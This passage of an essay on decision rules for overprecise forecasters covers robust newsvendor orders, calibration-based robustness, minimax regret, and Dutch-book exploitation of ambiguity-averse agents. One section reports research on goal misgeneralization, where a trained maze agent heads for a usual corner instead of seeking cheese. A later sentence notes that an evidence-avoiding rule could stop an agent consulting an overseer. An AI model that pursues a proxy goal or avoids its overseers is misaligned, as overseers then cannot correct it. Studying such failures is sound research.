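| 0.1 | 75 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 125 | 126 |
| 0.99 | 145 | 196 |

The worst case for an order of 126 is a 90% chance that customers want 93.5 units and a 10% chance that they want 158.5. No real shop has demand like that, and critics have objected that Scarf's rule guards against unrealistic situations. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, reply that the order matters in practice, not the distribution behind it. They show that the same orders would be optimal if demand followed a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, cut off at the low end. Its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The shop's own correction, based on ten errors, gave a Student-t distribution with ten degrees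 of freedom, which has much lighter tails. The heavy tails explain why the order from Scarf's rule is close to the normal order at moderate critical fractions but far from it at 0.99.

However, Scarf's rule takes the standard deviation as known, and that is the important input for an overprecise shop. If the shop uses its stated figure of 10, the rule gives an order of 113, the same as the uncorrected normal forecast. Correcting the spread adds about 12 units and planning for the worst shape adds one more, so a shop that relies on the rule alone guards against only the smaller of its two problems.

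### Letting the record choose the worst cases

Maxmin leaves the choice of set to the agent, and Scarf's rule takes the mean and standard deviation on trust. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, instead build the set of worst cases from guarantees about the forecaster's errors. A forecaster is fully calibrated if, whenever it gives a forecast v, the average outcome is v. This is hard to achieve or check when there are many possible outcomes. But a forecaster may pass some weaker tests. Each test multiplies the errors by a function h of the forecast and requires the average to be zero:

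E[h(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))] = 0,

where f(X) is the forecast and Y is the outcome. A function that equals 1 for forecasts above 50% and 0 otherwise, for example, tests whether the high forecasts are right on average.

Every test the forecaster passes rules out some ways it might be wrong. Among rules for turning forecasts into actions, the robust policy is the one with the highest expected utility in the worst case the tests haven't ruled out. The agent should trust the forecaster completely if it passes every possible test. If it isn't known to pass any, the agent should ignore the forecast and take the action whose worst outcome is best.

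For cases in between, Kiyani and colleagues prove that the agent should replace each forecast with a less favourable one and then take the best action for that. The replacement p minimises

(utility of the best action if p is right) + p × (weighted sum of the test functions at v).

The weights make the replacement forecasts pass the same tests as the real ones. An agent can calculate the weights once from past data, then find the replacement for each new forecast separately.

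In the wedding venue example, an outdoor venue is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while an indoor venue is always worth 6, so outdoors is better when the chance of rain is below 40%. Suppose a planner who makes this choice repeatedly knows only that the forecasts average 20% and that it rains on 20% of days. Booking outdoors every time is worth 8 on average, however the rain is distributed between days with high and low forecasts. No other policy can guarantee as much, because the chance of rain might be 20% every day, whatever the forecast. The robust planner therefore books outdoors even when the forecast is 90%. This is the safest policy in the sense Kiyani and colleagues use, but most people would think it reckless. A planner who has any reason to think the forecasts are informative should use them.

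The problem disappears if the forecaster is decision calibrated, meaning that its forecasts are right on average within each group that leads to the same action. For the planner, the average forecast below 40% must match how often it rains on those days, and the same must hold for forecasts above 40%. Kiyani and colleagues prove that trusting such a forecaster is again the robust policy, and that this remains true if the forecaster passes further tests.

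Suppose three quarters of the forecasts below 40% are 10% and the rest are 30%, so they average 15%. Decision calibration means that it rains on 15% of the days with these forecasts. Booking outdoors for all of those days is then worth 8.5 on average, even if the forecasts are too extreme and the chance of rain is really 15% every time. The trusting policy therefore does as well as it would if every forecast were right. No other policy does better when the forecasts are right, and the agent can't rule out that they are, so no other policy has a better worst case.

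This doesn't show that trusting the forecast is always best. If it never rained after a forecast of 10% and rained 60% of the time after one of 30%, the average would still be 15%. A planner who knew this could move indoors at 30% and get 9 instead of 8.5. Decision calibration protects the planner from a bad surprise, but it doesn't rule out a better policy.

An overprecise shop generally fails the test. At a critical fraction of 0.9, its uncorrected order of 113 should meet all demand 90% of the time, but under the corrected forecast it does so only 74% of the time. Correcting the forecasts until they pass would be enough for the shop to trust them again for this decision, even if they remained imperfect for others. With a limited record, the shop can show only that its forecasts pass approximately. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the loss from trusting the forecasts then grows at most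 in proportion to the remaining error.

### Two tests on real data

Kiyani and colleagues tried the robust policy on two problems. In one, the agent chose a staffing level for a bike-sharing scheme from a forecast of daily riders. In the other, it chose how much to invest in California housing from a forecast of house values. A small neural network made the forecasts. Its training guaranteed only that its errors averaged about zero when multiplied by the forecasts, so the robust policy relied on that guarantee alone.

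The experiments measured average utility on ordinary test data, then changed the outcomes to harm one policy or the other as much as the guarantee allowed.

| Problem and conditions | Trusting the forecast | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes, ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst case for the robust policy | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Bikes, worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
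| Housing, worst case for the robust policy | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Housing, worst case for trusting | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On ordinary data, caution lowered utility by 2% for bikes and 4% for housing. In the worst case for an agent that trusts its estimates, caution raised utility by 5% and 7%, respectively. If only these two situations could arise, caution would raise expected utility when the bad one had a probability above about 37% for bikes or 45% for housing, which are high thresholds. The bad cases were also artificial, so the experiments don't show how often an agent would meet anything like them.

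### The price of caution when the forecast was sound

The shop might have been unlucky in its ten forecasts, and its stated standard deviation of 10 might be right. At a unit cost of 9, its expected profit depends on its order and on the true standard deviation as follows.

| Order | Profit if the true figure is 10 | Profit if it is 19.5 | Profit if it is 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 (trusts the stated forecast) | 82 | 57 | 6 |
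| 75 (widens by 1.95) | 75 | 66 | 29 |
| 56 (plans for the widest case) | 56 | 56 | 40 |

If the stated forecast was sound, widening it costs the shop 9% of its profit and planning for the widest case costs 32%. Planning for the widest case earns 11 more than widening if the true standard deviation is 34, and 10 less if it is 19.5. To justify the smaller order, the shop would have to consider these two standard deviations about equally likely, but according to its record, the chance of 34 or more is only 2.5%. The shop may distrust that estimate, but the extra caution pays only if the estimate is too low by a very large factor. A shop that would go bankrupt below a profit of 35 might still prefer the order of 56, although expected utility could already justify that choice by giving bankruptcy a very low utility.

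Scarf's rule costs much less in ordinary conditions. If demand is normal with a standard deviation of 19.5, ordering 126 instead of 125 lowers expected profit by less than 0.1. Even at a critical fraction of 0.99, the 51 extra units reduce it only from 985 to 980, because each unit costs so little. The exception is a shop with a very thin margin. At a critical fraction of 0.03, the worst case includes a 3.7% chance of no customers, enough to make expected profit negative. Under the rule, the shop therefore orders nothing, although it could expect to make about 17 under normal demand.

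The cost therefore depends mostly on how many bad cases the agent allows for. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if the set of possible errors is too large, the theory may offer little useful guidance on the decision. The shop could keep the set small by using its record to set the spread and planning for the worst case only for what it can't learn from the record, such as the shape of the tails. At a unit cost of 9, it would then order 74 units, one fewer than if it had only widened the forecast.

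## Does minimising regret avoid excess caution?

The shop could also stop using probabilities and rely only on a range. Suppose it is confident that demand will be between 68 and 132, its 90% range after widening, but doesn't trust any particular distribution inside that range. A maxmin shop chooses the order with the best worst-case profit. The worst case for every order is demand of 68, when any units above 68 go to waste. The shop therefore orders 68 units whether they cost 1 or 9 each. When they cost 1, it risks missing 64 sales at a profit of 9 each to avoid losing 1 per unsold unit.

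In 1951 Leonard Savage discussed a different rule. The regret of an option is the gap between its payoff and the payoff of the best option the agent could have chosen, given how things turned out. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If w(c, s) is the payoff of option c in state s, Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, writes the rule as

minimise over c: maximum over s of [maximum over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)].

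### Ordering from a range

The best order is always the one that equals demand. If the shop orders q units and demand is higher, it regrets the missed profit, and this regret is largest when demand is 132. If demand is lower, it regrets the wasted cost, and this regret is largest when demand is 68:

largest regret from running out = (price − cost) × (132 − q)

largest regret from leftovers = cost × (q − 68).

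Raising q shrinks the regret from running out and increases the regret from leftovers, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving for q gives

order = 68 + critical fraction × (132 − 68).

| Unit cost | Maxmin order | Its largest regret | Minimax-regret order | Its largest regret | Best order if demand is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 576 | 126 | 58 | 125 |
| 5 | 68 | 320 | 100 | 160 | 100 |
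| 9 | 68 | 64 | 74 | 58 | 75 |

The regret orders are what a shop would order if it thought every level of demand between 68 and 132 was equally likely. They are almost the same as the best orders for the corrected normal forecast, which has a standard deviation of 19.5. If that forecast is right and units cost 1, the maxmin order loses 30% of the expected profit, while the regret order loses almost none.

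According to *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012), Perakis and Roels proposed minimax regret for this problem in 2008 because they considered maxmin too conservative. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* derives order quantities for shops that also know something about the mean, variance or shape of demand. *Robust multi-market newsvendor models with interval demand data* (Lin and Ng, 2011) applies the rule to a shop that must also choose which markets to sell in.

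The rule doesn't correct the range itself. With the original range of 84 to 116 and a unit cost of 1, the shop would order 113, the same as when it trusted its stated forecast. Under the rule, the shop also never orders beyond the range it is given, although one outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% range. At a critical fraction of 0.99, it orders 131, compared with 145 under the normal forecast.

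### Evidence that maxmin ignores

Savage called maxmin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can lead an agent to ignore any amount of evidence. Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients, and nobody knows how many a new one cures. A doctor can run a trial and then choose. If the new treatment cures only 49%, a lucky trial could still lead a doctor who is willing to switch to do so, which makes the expected cure rate slightly less than 50%. Only a doctor who never switches can guarantee an expected cure rate of 50%, so the maxmin doctor sticks with the old treatment whatever the trial finds.

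Minimax regret also counts the patients whom a better new treatment would have cured. When a trial gives two unfamiliar treatments to equal numbers of patients, the minimax-regret rule is to pick the one with the higher success rate. Manski contrasts this with a standard significance test, which keeps one treatment unless the evidence against it is strong. With 145 patients per treatment, the largest possible regret is 1 percentage point for picking the better performer and 5 points for using the test. The test tightly limits the chance of a needless switch but allows a high chance of missing a real improvement.

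A regret minimiser can undervalue evidence too. Parmigiani showed in 1992 that a regret minimiser would never pay for certain relevant experiments. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that there is always some experiment a regret minimiser would pay for, whereas in some problems a maxmin agent would pay for none. Bayesians also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments, so such a refusal is weak evidence against a decision rule.

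### Decisions from a miscalibrated forecast

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) applies minimax regret to yes-or-no decisions. Suppose treating a patient who has a disease gains 19, and treating a healthy one loses 1. If the true risk of disease is r, treatment gains 19r − (1 − r) = 20r − 1 on average, so a doctor with calibrated forecasts should treat when the risk exceeds 5%.

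Now suppose the forecast is 4%, but the true rate among patients with any given forecast may differ from it by up to 8 percentage points, so the true risk is between 0 and 12%. Not treating forgoes an expected gain of 1.4 if the risk is 12%, and treating causes a loss of 1 if the risk is zero, so treating has the smaller maximum regret. If the forecast could be wrong by only 3 points, the risk would be between 1% and 7%. The maximum regret would then be 0.4 for not treating and 0.8 for treating, so the doctor should leave the patient untreated.

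Write t for the ordinary threshold and α for the largest calibration error. Rothblum and Yona prove that the best threshold is

- t, if t is between α and 1 − α
- 2t − α, if t is between α/2 and α
- zero, so that everyone gets treatment, if t is below α/2.

The same rule applies in reverse to thresholds near 100%. The threshold moves only near the ends of the scale, because a risk can't be below 0% or above 100%. A forecast of 4% can be 8 points too low but only 4 points too high. In the middle of the scale, errors in the two directions balance, so the doctor can use the forecast as it stands.

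Rothblum and Yona tested thresholds of this kind on records of 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. Because the version above was often too cautious, they used a variant that assumes a limit on the average calibration error. The variant helped when they had fitted the model to few patients. With more data, assuming a large error lowered the benefit of using the model. They also evaluated the model separately on patients who had been short of oxygen, which the model didn't take into account. For these patients, the ordinary threshold was sometimes worse than ignoring the model, and assuming an average error of 20 points removed the harm.

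The method takes α as given and doesn't use the direction of past errors. If 7% of the patients with 4% forecasts turned out to have the disease, the doctor can simply recalibrate to 7% and treat. The method is more useful when the doctor expects errors but can't tell whether the forecasts will be too high or too low.

### An option nobody chooses

Regret depends on what else the agent could have done, so adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose an agent can choose a or b, and there are two possible states.

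| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret without c | Largest regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| b | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| c | 0 | 9 | – | 6 |

Between a and b, the agent picks a. If c is also available, the agent picks b, because c raises the best possible payoff in state 2 from 5 to 9, which increases a's regret in that state.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that removing an option the agent wouldn't choose shouldn't change its choice. The shop violates it too. At a unit cost of 1, it orders 126 units when its supplier can deliver any number. If the supplier can deliver at most 126, the largest profit the shop could miss is smaller, and the formula gives 68 + 0.9 × (126 − 68) ≈ 120. The shop now orders fewer units, even though ordering 126 is still possible and just as profitable as before.

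Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. Manski replies that Chernoff supported the principle only with his own intuition, and that violating it matters only if it makes the agent worse off. A regret minimiser need never pick an option that another one matches or beats in every state. Amartya Sen similarly argued that judging a rule by such axioms requires looking at the context of the decision.

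Under the normal forecast, the smaller order costs the shop only about 1 out of an expected profit of 866, which supports Manski. The violation is also limited. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018), adding an option never affects the choice between the others unless it is strictly the best in some state. If c paid 4 in state 2 instead of 9, the agent would still pick a. But whoever controls the menu can still influence the choice by adding options the agent will reject, and the agent has no good reason to let them.

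### Plans that come undone

Menus also change over time, because each action rules out some plans. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2016) describes a student with an exam in two days. The numbers here fit the paper's conditions.

| Plan | Payoff if the exam is hard | Payoff if it is easy | Largest regret on day one | Largest regret on day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
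| Study both days | 6 | 0 | 5 | – |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

On day one, the student decides to play and then study. On day two, it is too late to study on both days. If the student drops the plan of studying on both days from the comparison, playing again has the smaller regret, so the student never studies, even though nothing about the exam has changed. If the student keeps comparing the remaining plans with that one, their regrets stay at 3 and 4 and the student sticks to the original plan.

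Halpern and Leung prove that such reversals can't happen if the agent learns nothing new and keeps every forgone option in the comparison. Many decision theorists consider it irrational to care about options that no longer exist, but a regret minimiser that ignores them can't always follow its own plans. Two problems may leave it with the same remaining options even though their forgone options made different plans best at the start. It will then make the same choice in both and abandon one of the plans.

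Learning can cause reversals even when no option disappears. In Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, someone who bets on red rather than black has up to a 2/3 chance of missing a win on black, while someone who bets on black has exactly a 1/3 chance of missing a win on red. A regret minimiser therefore bets on black, whereas a maxmin agent bets on red.

Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution in its set. The chance of red could be anything from 1/3, if there are 60 black balls, to 1, if there are none. Betting on black could mean missing a certain win, so the agent switches to red.

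The switch seems unreasonable. The ball had only a 1/3 chance of not being yellow if the urn held no black balls, but was certain not to be yellow if it held 60. Learning that the ball isn't yellow is therefore evidence for many black balls, which an agent ignores if it only updates each distribution separately.

Halpern and Leung's remedy is to give each distribution a weight, multiply its expected regret by that weight, and minimise the largest product. All the weights can start at 1. After each observation, the agent multiplies every weight by the probability that its distribution gave to the observation, then rescales them so that the largest is 1. In the urn, the weight of the distribution without black balls drops to 1/3. The largest weighted regret is then 1/3 for betting on black and 2/3 for betting on red, so the agent keeps its original bet on black.

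Weights don't prevent every reversal. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that keeps forgone options in the comparison is dynamically consistent if its set of beliefs also meets a condition called rectangularity. Without weights, this roughly means that the set must include every combination of a view about how likely the news is and a view about what the news would imply. For the urn, one such combination is that the ball is certainly not yellow and that any non-yellow ball is certainly red. Together these make red certain from the start, so consistency can require the agent to plan for something it knows is false, since only 30 of the 90 balls are red.

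### Learning from the record

The weights also matter for an agent with a record of its own errors. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 10% and 90%, and it lands heads 80 times in 100 tosses. If the agent updates each possible chance separately, the next toss could still have any chance of heads from 10% to 90%. With weights, a chance of 80% gets a weight of 1, 70% gets 0.08 and 60% gets about 0.0001.

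The shop can do the same with its widening factor. Given its ten past errors, a factor of 1.95 has a weight of 1, and 1.4 and 3.4 have weights of about 0.25 and 0.11. A factor of 1, which would mean that the stated forecasts were sound, has a weight of less than 0.001. These are the orders at a unit cost of 9, if demand is normal with a mean of 100:

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Expected profit with a factor of 1.95 | 75 |
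| Maxmin, with a factor between 1.4 and 3.4 | 56 |
| Minimax regret compared with knowing demand | 56 |
| Minimax regret compared with knowing the factor | 70 |
| Weighted regret compared with knowing demand | 74 |

Halpern and Leung measure regret against what the agent would have earned had it known the outcome. A shop that knew demand in advance would earn 100 on average whatever the factor is, because the factor doesn't change the mean. Its expected regret is 100 minus its expected profit, so minimising the largest expected regret is the same as maximising the lowest expected profit (maxmin). The shop is less cautious if it compares its profit with what it could have earned by knowing the factor but not demand. Minimax regret avoids excess caution here only if the agent uses this second comparison or weights.

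With weights, the shop orders 74 and doesn't need a cut-off for which factors to consider. More data would bring the weighted rule ever closer to maximising expected utility, provided the errors keep coming from the same distribution, as with repeated tosses of one coin.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objects that minimax expected regret fits poorly with learning. She considers the adversarial bandit problem the closest match. In it, an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines while an opponent sets their payouts. The agent can learn to do almost as well as if it had always played the best single machine, but this usually assumes that the opponent doesn't react to the agent's choices. If the opponent does react, the agent can't infer from past payouts what it would have earned by playing differently. When actions also change the situations the agent will face later,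 Kosoy argues, learning to keep regret low against an opponent takes an impractical amount of data. She prefers a weighted form of maxmin. Her objection matters less to the shop, whose customers don't respond to its forecasts, than to a trader whose competitors respond to its trades.

### Training agents to minimise regret

Some AI researchers train an agent by having a second program search for situations where the agent's regret is high. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so a mouse could do well on average by always going there, without learning to look for cheese.

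In test mazes with the cheese elsewhere, agents trained on randomly chosen mazes failed to look for it unless it had been away from the corner in about 10% of the training mazes. With the regret-based methods, 1% was enough, because these methods found the rare mazes in which the mouse did badly and trained on them more often. Maxmin training can fail at this task when some mazes are impossible to solve. Every agent scores zero in those mazes, so agents can't be ranked by their worst case. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so a search for high regret skips them.

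Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that if an agent's largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of mazes. But the training program needs the best achievable score in each maze. In a harder task with keys and chests, it estimated that score from the best the agent had reached. High scores were rare in the mazes that mattered, so the estimates were unreliable, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) continues work on better estimates.

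## Can a cautious agent be exploited?

Agents can lose money to others in different ways, and the losses don't all reveal the same fault. The regret minimiser who bet on black in Ellsberg's urn switched to red at no charge on hearing that the ball wasn't yellow. But if somebody charges for each switch, an agent like this can lose money for no benefit, and critics often take such losses as proof that cautious rules are irrational.

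An agent may accept a set of bets that together lose whatever happens, like the person who paid 60 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for a ticket on no rain. It may make a series of trades that each look good but together leave it worse off than not trading. Or it may trade at prices it considers fair with someone who knows more, and lose on average.

### A trader who knows the record

No set of bets can guarantee a coherent agent a loss, however narrow its ranges are. If the agent also updates by conditionalising, no series of trades can guarantee a loss either. The agent accepts a trade only when its expected gain is at least zero. Averaged over everything the agent might have learned by then, the expected gain is also at least zero under its starting credences. This holds for every trade in the series, so the series as a whole can't be certain to lose.

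But someone who knows the agent's record can still expect to profit. Suppose the shop uses its stated forecast to price tickets that pay a dollar, and will buy or sell at those prices. A trader who knows that the standard deviation should be 19.5 instead of 10 picks which offers to accept.

| Ticket pays if demand is | Shop's price | Value on the corrected forecast | Trader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
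| above 100 | 50 cents | 50 cents | Leave it |
| between 93 and 107 | 50 cents | 27 cents | Sell |
| above 120 | 2 cents | 15 cents | Buy |
| below 80 | 2 cents | 15 cents | Buy |

The trader can profit without knowing whether demand will be high or low. The last two tickets together cost less than 5 cents and pay a dollar about 30% of the time, so a trader who buys both usually loses but gains about 26 cents on average. Once the shop sets its prices from the corrected forecast, knowing the record no longer helps the trader.

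### Distrusting tomorrow's judgement

An agent may know about its overprecision and still expect to forget to correct for it when it matters. Suppose the shop's manager knows that tomorrow they will state a range for demand and be 90% sure of it, but that such ranges are right only 60% of the time. Today the manager would sell a trader a ticket that pays $1 if demand falls inside tomorrow's range for 60 cents, and tomorrow they would buy it back for 90 cents. The trader gains 30 cents whatever demand turns out to be.

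The trader can profit even if the manager is only 50% likely to become so confident. The trader buys the ticket on the condition that the sale is cancelled if the overconfidence doesn't appear, and also makes an even-money bet of 15 cents that it won't appear. The trader gains 15 cents either way, because if the overconfidence does appear, the 30 cents made on the ticket more than covers the 15 lost on the bet.

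The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used bets like these in 1984 to defend a principle he called Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

Here P₀ is your credence now and P₁ is your credence later. Under this rule, if you suppose that you will later be 90% sure of something, you should now be 90% sure of it on that supposition. The manager breaks the rule by answering 60%. But most philosophers find the rule implausible, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016). In David Christensen's counterexample, a drug makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you will take the drug gives you no reason to believe now that you can fly.

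In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) tests whether a guaranteed loss reveals incoherence by checking whether the same bets would lose in every possible situation, including those in which the agent's beliefs are different. The two tickets on rain and no rain reveal incoherence, because they lose money together whatever the buyer believes. The manager's guaranteed loss depends on becoming overconfident tomorrow; otherwise, the manager would keep the 60 cents and pay out only if demand fell inside the range. Briggs calls the manager's condition self-doubt, which means suspecting that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. Self-doubt can be entirely appropriate, for example when the agent has good evidence that it will make such a mistake. Failing to conditionalise, however, counts as incoherence under the test.

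*Diachronic Dutch Books* argues that the test sets too high a standard and wrongly treats some self-doubt as incoherence. The manager's case doesn't depend on whether this is right, because raising today's credence to 90% would remove the trader's sure profit only by making the manager overconfident a day earlier.

Briggs replaces van Fraassen's rule with

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which you expect the later credence to exceed what your evidence will then support. For the manager, D is 0.3. Someone who expects to overrate the evidence as much as to underrate it has a D of zero and can follow the original rule despite being fallible. The shop's forecasts of the level of demand are like this, because its errors have no known direction. Its confidence in its ranges does err in a known direction, so the manager should correct tomorrow's 90% to 60% before trading. The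 ticket then has the same price on both days and the trader's profit disappears.

### Trading on Ellsberg's urn

A maxmin agent can lose money through a series of trades even if it applies its rule correctly. Suppose the agent has a ticket that pays a dollar if a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn (30 red, 60 black or yellow in unknown proportion) is red or yellow. The ticket's chance of winning could be as low as 1/3, while a ticket on black or yellow has a chance of exactly 2/3, so the agent pays a trader 10 cents to swap.

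The trader then looks at the ball and reports whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent updates as the regret minimiser did, so red now has a chance of at least 1/3, while black's chance could be zero. The agent therefore pays another 10 cents to get its old ticket back.

| Ball | Result if the agent had kept its ticket | Result after trading |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Black | $0.00 | −$0.20 |
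| Yellow | $1.00 | $0.90 |

The agent ends up worse off whichever colour is drawn, but it has a reason to change its mind. Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the news makes the chances less certain. Before the news, the agent knew that a ticket on black or yellow had a 2/3 chance of winning, because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. Once yellow is ruled out, the same ticket's chance could be anything from zero to 2/3. An agent that dislikes unknown chances may therefore reasonably change its preference, though it still loses the 20 cents.

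A different way of updating wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent treats the news as strong evidence for many black balls and keeps its ticket on black or yellow. The trader can then start by giving it a ticket on black alone. The agent pays to swap black for red, because red has the higher guaranteed chance of winning, and pays to swap back when it hears that the ball isn't yellow. Once yellow is impossible, choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" is the same as choosing between red and black. But before the news, an agent with Ellsberg's pattern of preferences favours red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", so any preference it has after the news contradicts one of these.

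Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* describes the resulting trade-off. An agent would like to be free to hold any attitude to unknown probabilities, to judge each choice only by what can still happen, and to carry out the plans it made at the start. It can't fully have all three, so it must give something up to avoid the trader's fees.

### Sticking to the plan

The simplest way for the agent to avoid exploitation is to make a plan and keep to it. It pays once for the ticket on black or yellow, ignores its later wish to switch, and ends up with the 2/3 chance it wanted.

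Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) object in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that such an agent lets irrelevant past costs affect its decisions. In their example, given here with the colours of Ellsberg's urn, the agent can pay $3 in advance to win $10 if the ball is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, the agent can win $10 by betting correctly on red or black.

| Plan | Lowest expected gain |
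|---|---|
| Don't pay, bet on red | $3.33 |
| Don't pay, bet on black | $0 |
| Pay $3, bet on red | $0.33 |
| Pay $3, bet on black | $3.67 |

The best plan is to pay and then bet on black. If the advance payment were above $3.33, the best plan would be not to pay and to bet on red. But once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the payment is gone whichever colour the agent picks, so an agent that has paid faces the same bets as one that hasn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider a choice rational only if the person wouldn't regret it after seeing a full analysis, and they think anyone would be embarrassed to let a past payment decide the colour.

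Siniscalchi replies that the payment doesn't drive the choice. Even if the price were zero, an agent that followed the best plan from each starting point would bet on black after taking the yellow prize and on red after declining it. This seems right. The agent is influenced by a prize it could have won if the ball had been yellow, much as a regret minimiser is influenced by options it rejected. Calling this a sunk-cost mistake makes it sound more familiar than it is, but it is still odd to choose between red and black based on an outcome that is no longer possible.

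The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed that the agent adjust its beliefs so that the original plan remains best. In the example, an agent that has paid $3 would discard every possibility with fewer than 15 black balls, which is just enough to make black as good as red, while an agent that hasn't paid would keep them all. Two agents with the same information about the urn would therefore disagree about how many black balls it might hold.

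Siniscalchi also dislikes this proposal and gives a starker case. Suppose the urn has at most 30 black balls. If yellow also pays a dollar, betting on black is one of the best plans, and an agent that adjusts its beliefs to fit that plan is left with only one possibility, exactly 30 black balls. If yellow pays nothing, the agent still considers every number from zero to 30 possible. The prize for yellow thus determines whether the agent has any doubt about the number of black balls, although it is not evidence about what the urn contains.

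An agent can avoid this by keeping its honest beliefs and refusing to reconsider its plan. The plan has to cover every piece of news that might matter, and the agent has to follow it even when its current beliefs favour a different action. Bradley and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense in the urn case, because an agent that cares about known chances would be ignoring a change in those chances.

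### Foreseeing the switch

Alternatively, the agent can predict its later choices and plan around them. If it knows that the trader will report on yellow, it knows that it would swap back to its original ticket. So it refuses the first swap and pays no fees, but it misses out on the ticket with a 2/3 chance of winning.

This agent would rather not hear the trader's report. Without it, the agent can keep the ticket on black or yellow, with a guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning, but it expects that hearing the report would leave it with red or yellow, where it can count on only 1/3. It would pay up to 33 cents to avoid the report. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange, since the agent is cautious because it lacks reliable information. They compare it to a statistician who refuses to look at all the available data.

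Siniscalchi answers that the agent refuses the report so that it can carry out its preferred plan, not because it dislikes information itself. If it could commit in advance to any plan, it would never turn down free information, because it could always commit to ignoring what it learned.

Changing the bets separates the two effects. Suppose the agent can choose only between a ticket on red or yellow and a ticket on black. Without further information, the better ticket guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning. If the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before choosing, it could plan to take the red-or-yellow ticket if it is and the black ticket if it isn't. This plan wins on black or yellow, a 2/3 chance. But the agent foresees that it would take the red-or-yellow ticket even when the ball isn't yellow, which brings its guaranteed chance back to 1/3. The information would double the guaranteed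 chance for an agent that could keep to a plan, but it is worth nothing to this agent.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this defence. They argue that a smoker who throws away the cigarettes is restraining a physical urge that reasoning can't remove, whereas a maxmin agent's temptation comes from a rule it invented and can drop if it doesn't like the results. Siniscalchi thinks this distinction fails. In his view, an agent that has reconsidered its preferences and decided to keep them has no reason to be ashamed, and an economist who disapproves is only expressing a taste.

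That may be a fair description of an agent whose preferences are settled, but it doesn't help one that is still choosing a rule because its record has shown it to be overprecise. Such an agent needs to learn about its errors, so a rule that sometimes makes it pay to avoid evidence is a serious handicap. The same tendency could stop it from consulting an overseer. Foresight also protects the agent only from offers it expects. If the trader sells it the black-or-yellow ticket and only then mentions looking at the ball, the agent may still pay both fees.

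Bradley and Stefánsson suggest another way to accept foresight. They question the assumption that a plan carried out in steps is worth as much as a single bet with the same prizes. An agent could prefer black or yellow when it has to choose only once, and red or yellow when it expects to receive information partway through. Its preferences would then be consistent, but it could value two arrangements differently even if they pay the same in every case.

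### Restricting the set of probabilities

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, both economists, proposed in 2003 that maxmin agents use only sets of probabilities that can't produce such reversals. Their condition is the rectangularity that came up with regret. For any two distributions P and Q in the set and any piece of news E, the set must also contain the combination

R(outcome) = P(E) × Q(outcome | E).

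Al-Najjar and Weinstein check this condition on the urn. If 60 balls are yellow, the chance that the ball isn't yellow is 1/3. If no balls are yellow, a ball that isn't yellow has a 1/3 chance of being red. Combining the two gives red a chance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but the agent knows that a third of the balls are red, so its original set fails the condition.

Adding all the missing combinations stops the trader. The chance of red now ranges from 1/9 to 1, so a ticket on black or yellow, which wins whenever the ball isn't red, could have no chance of winning, while a ticket on red or yellow still has at least a 1/3 chance. The agent therefore keeps its original ticket from the start and never pays a fee. But it has to treat the black-or-yellow ticket, which has a known 2/3 chance of winning, as one that might be certain to lose, so it no longer shows Ellsberg's pattern.

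The agent could instead keep its original set and apply the theory only when the condition holds, for example when it will learn whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't exclude ordinary news just because it creates problems for the theory.

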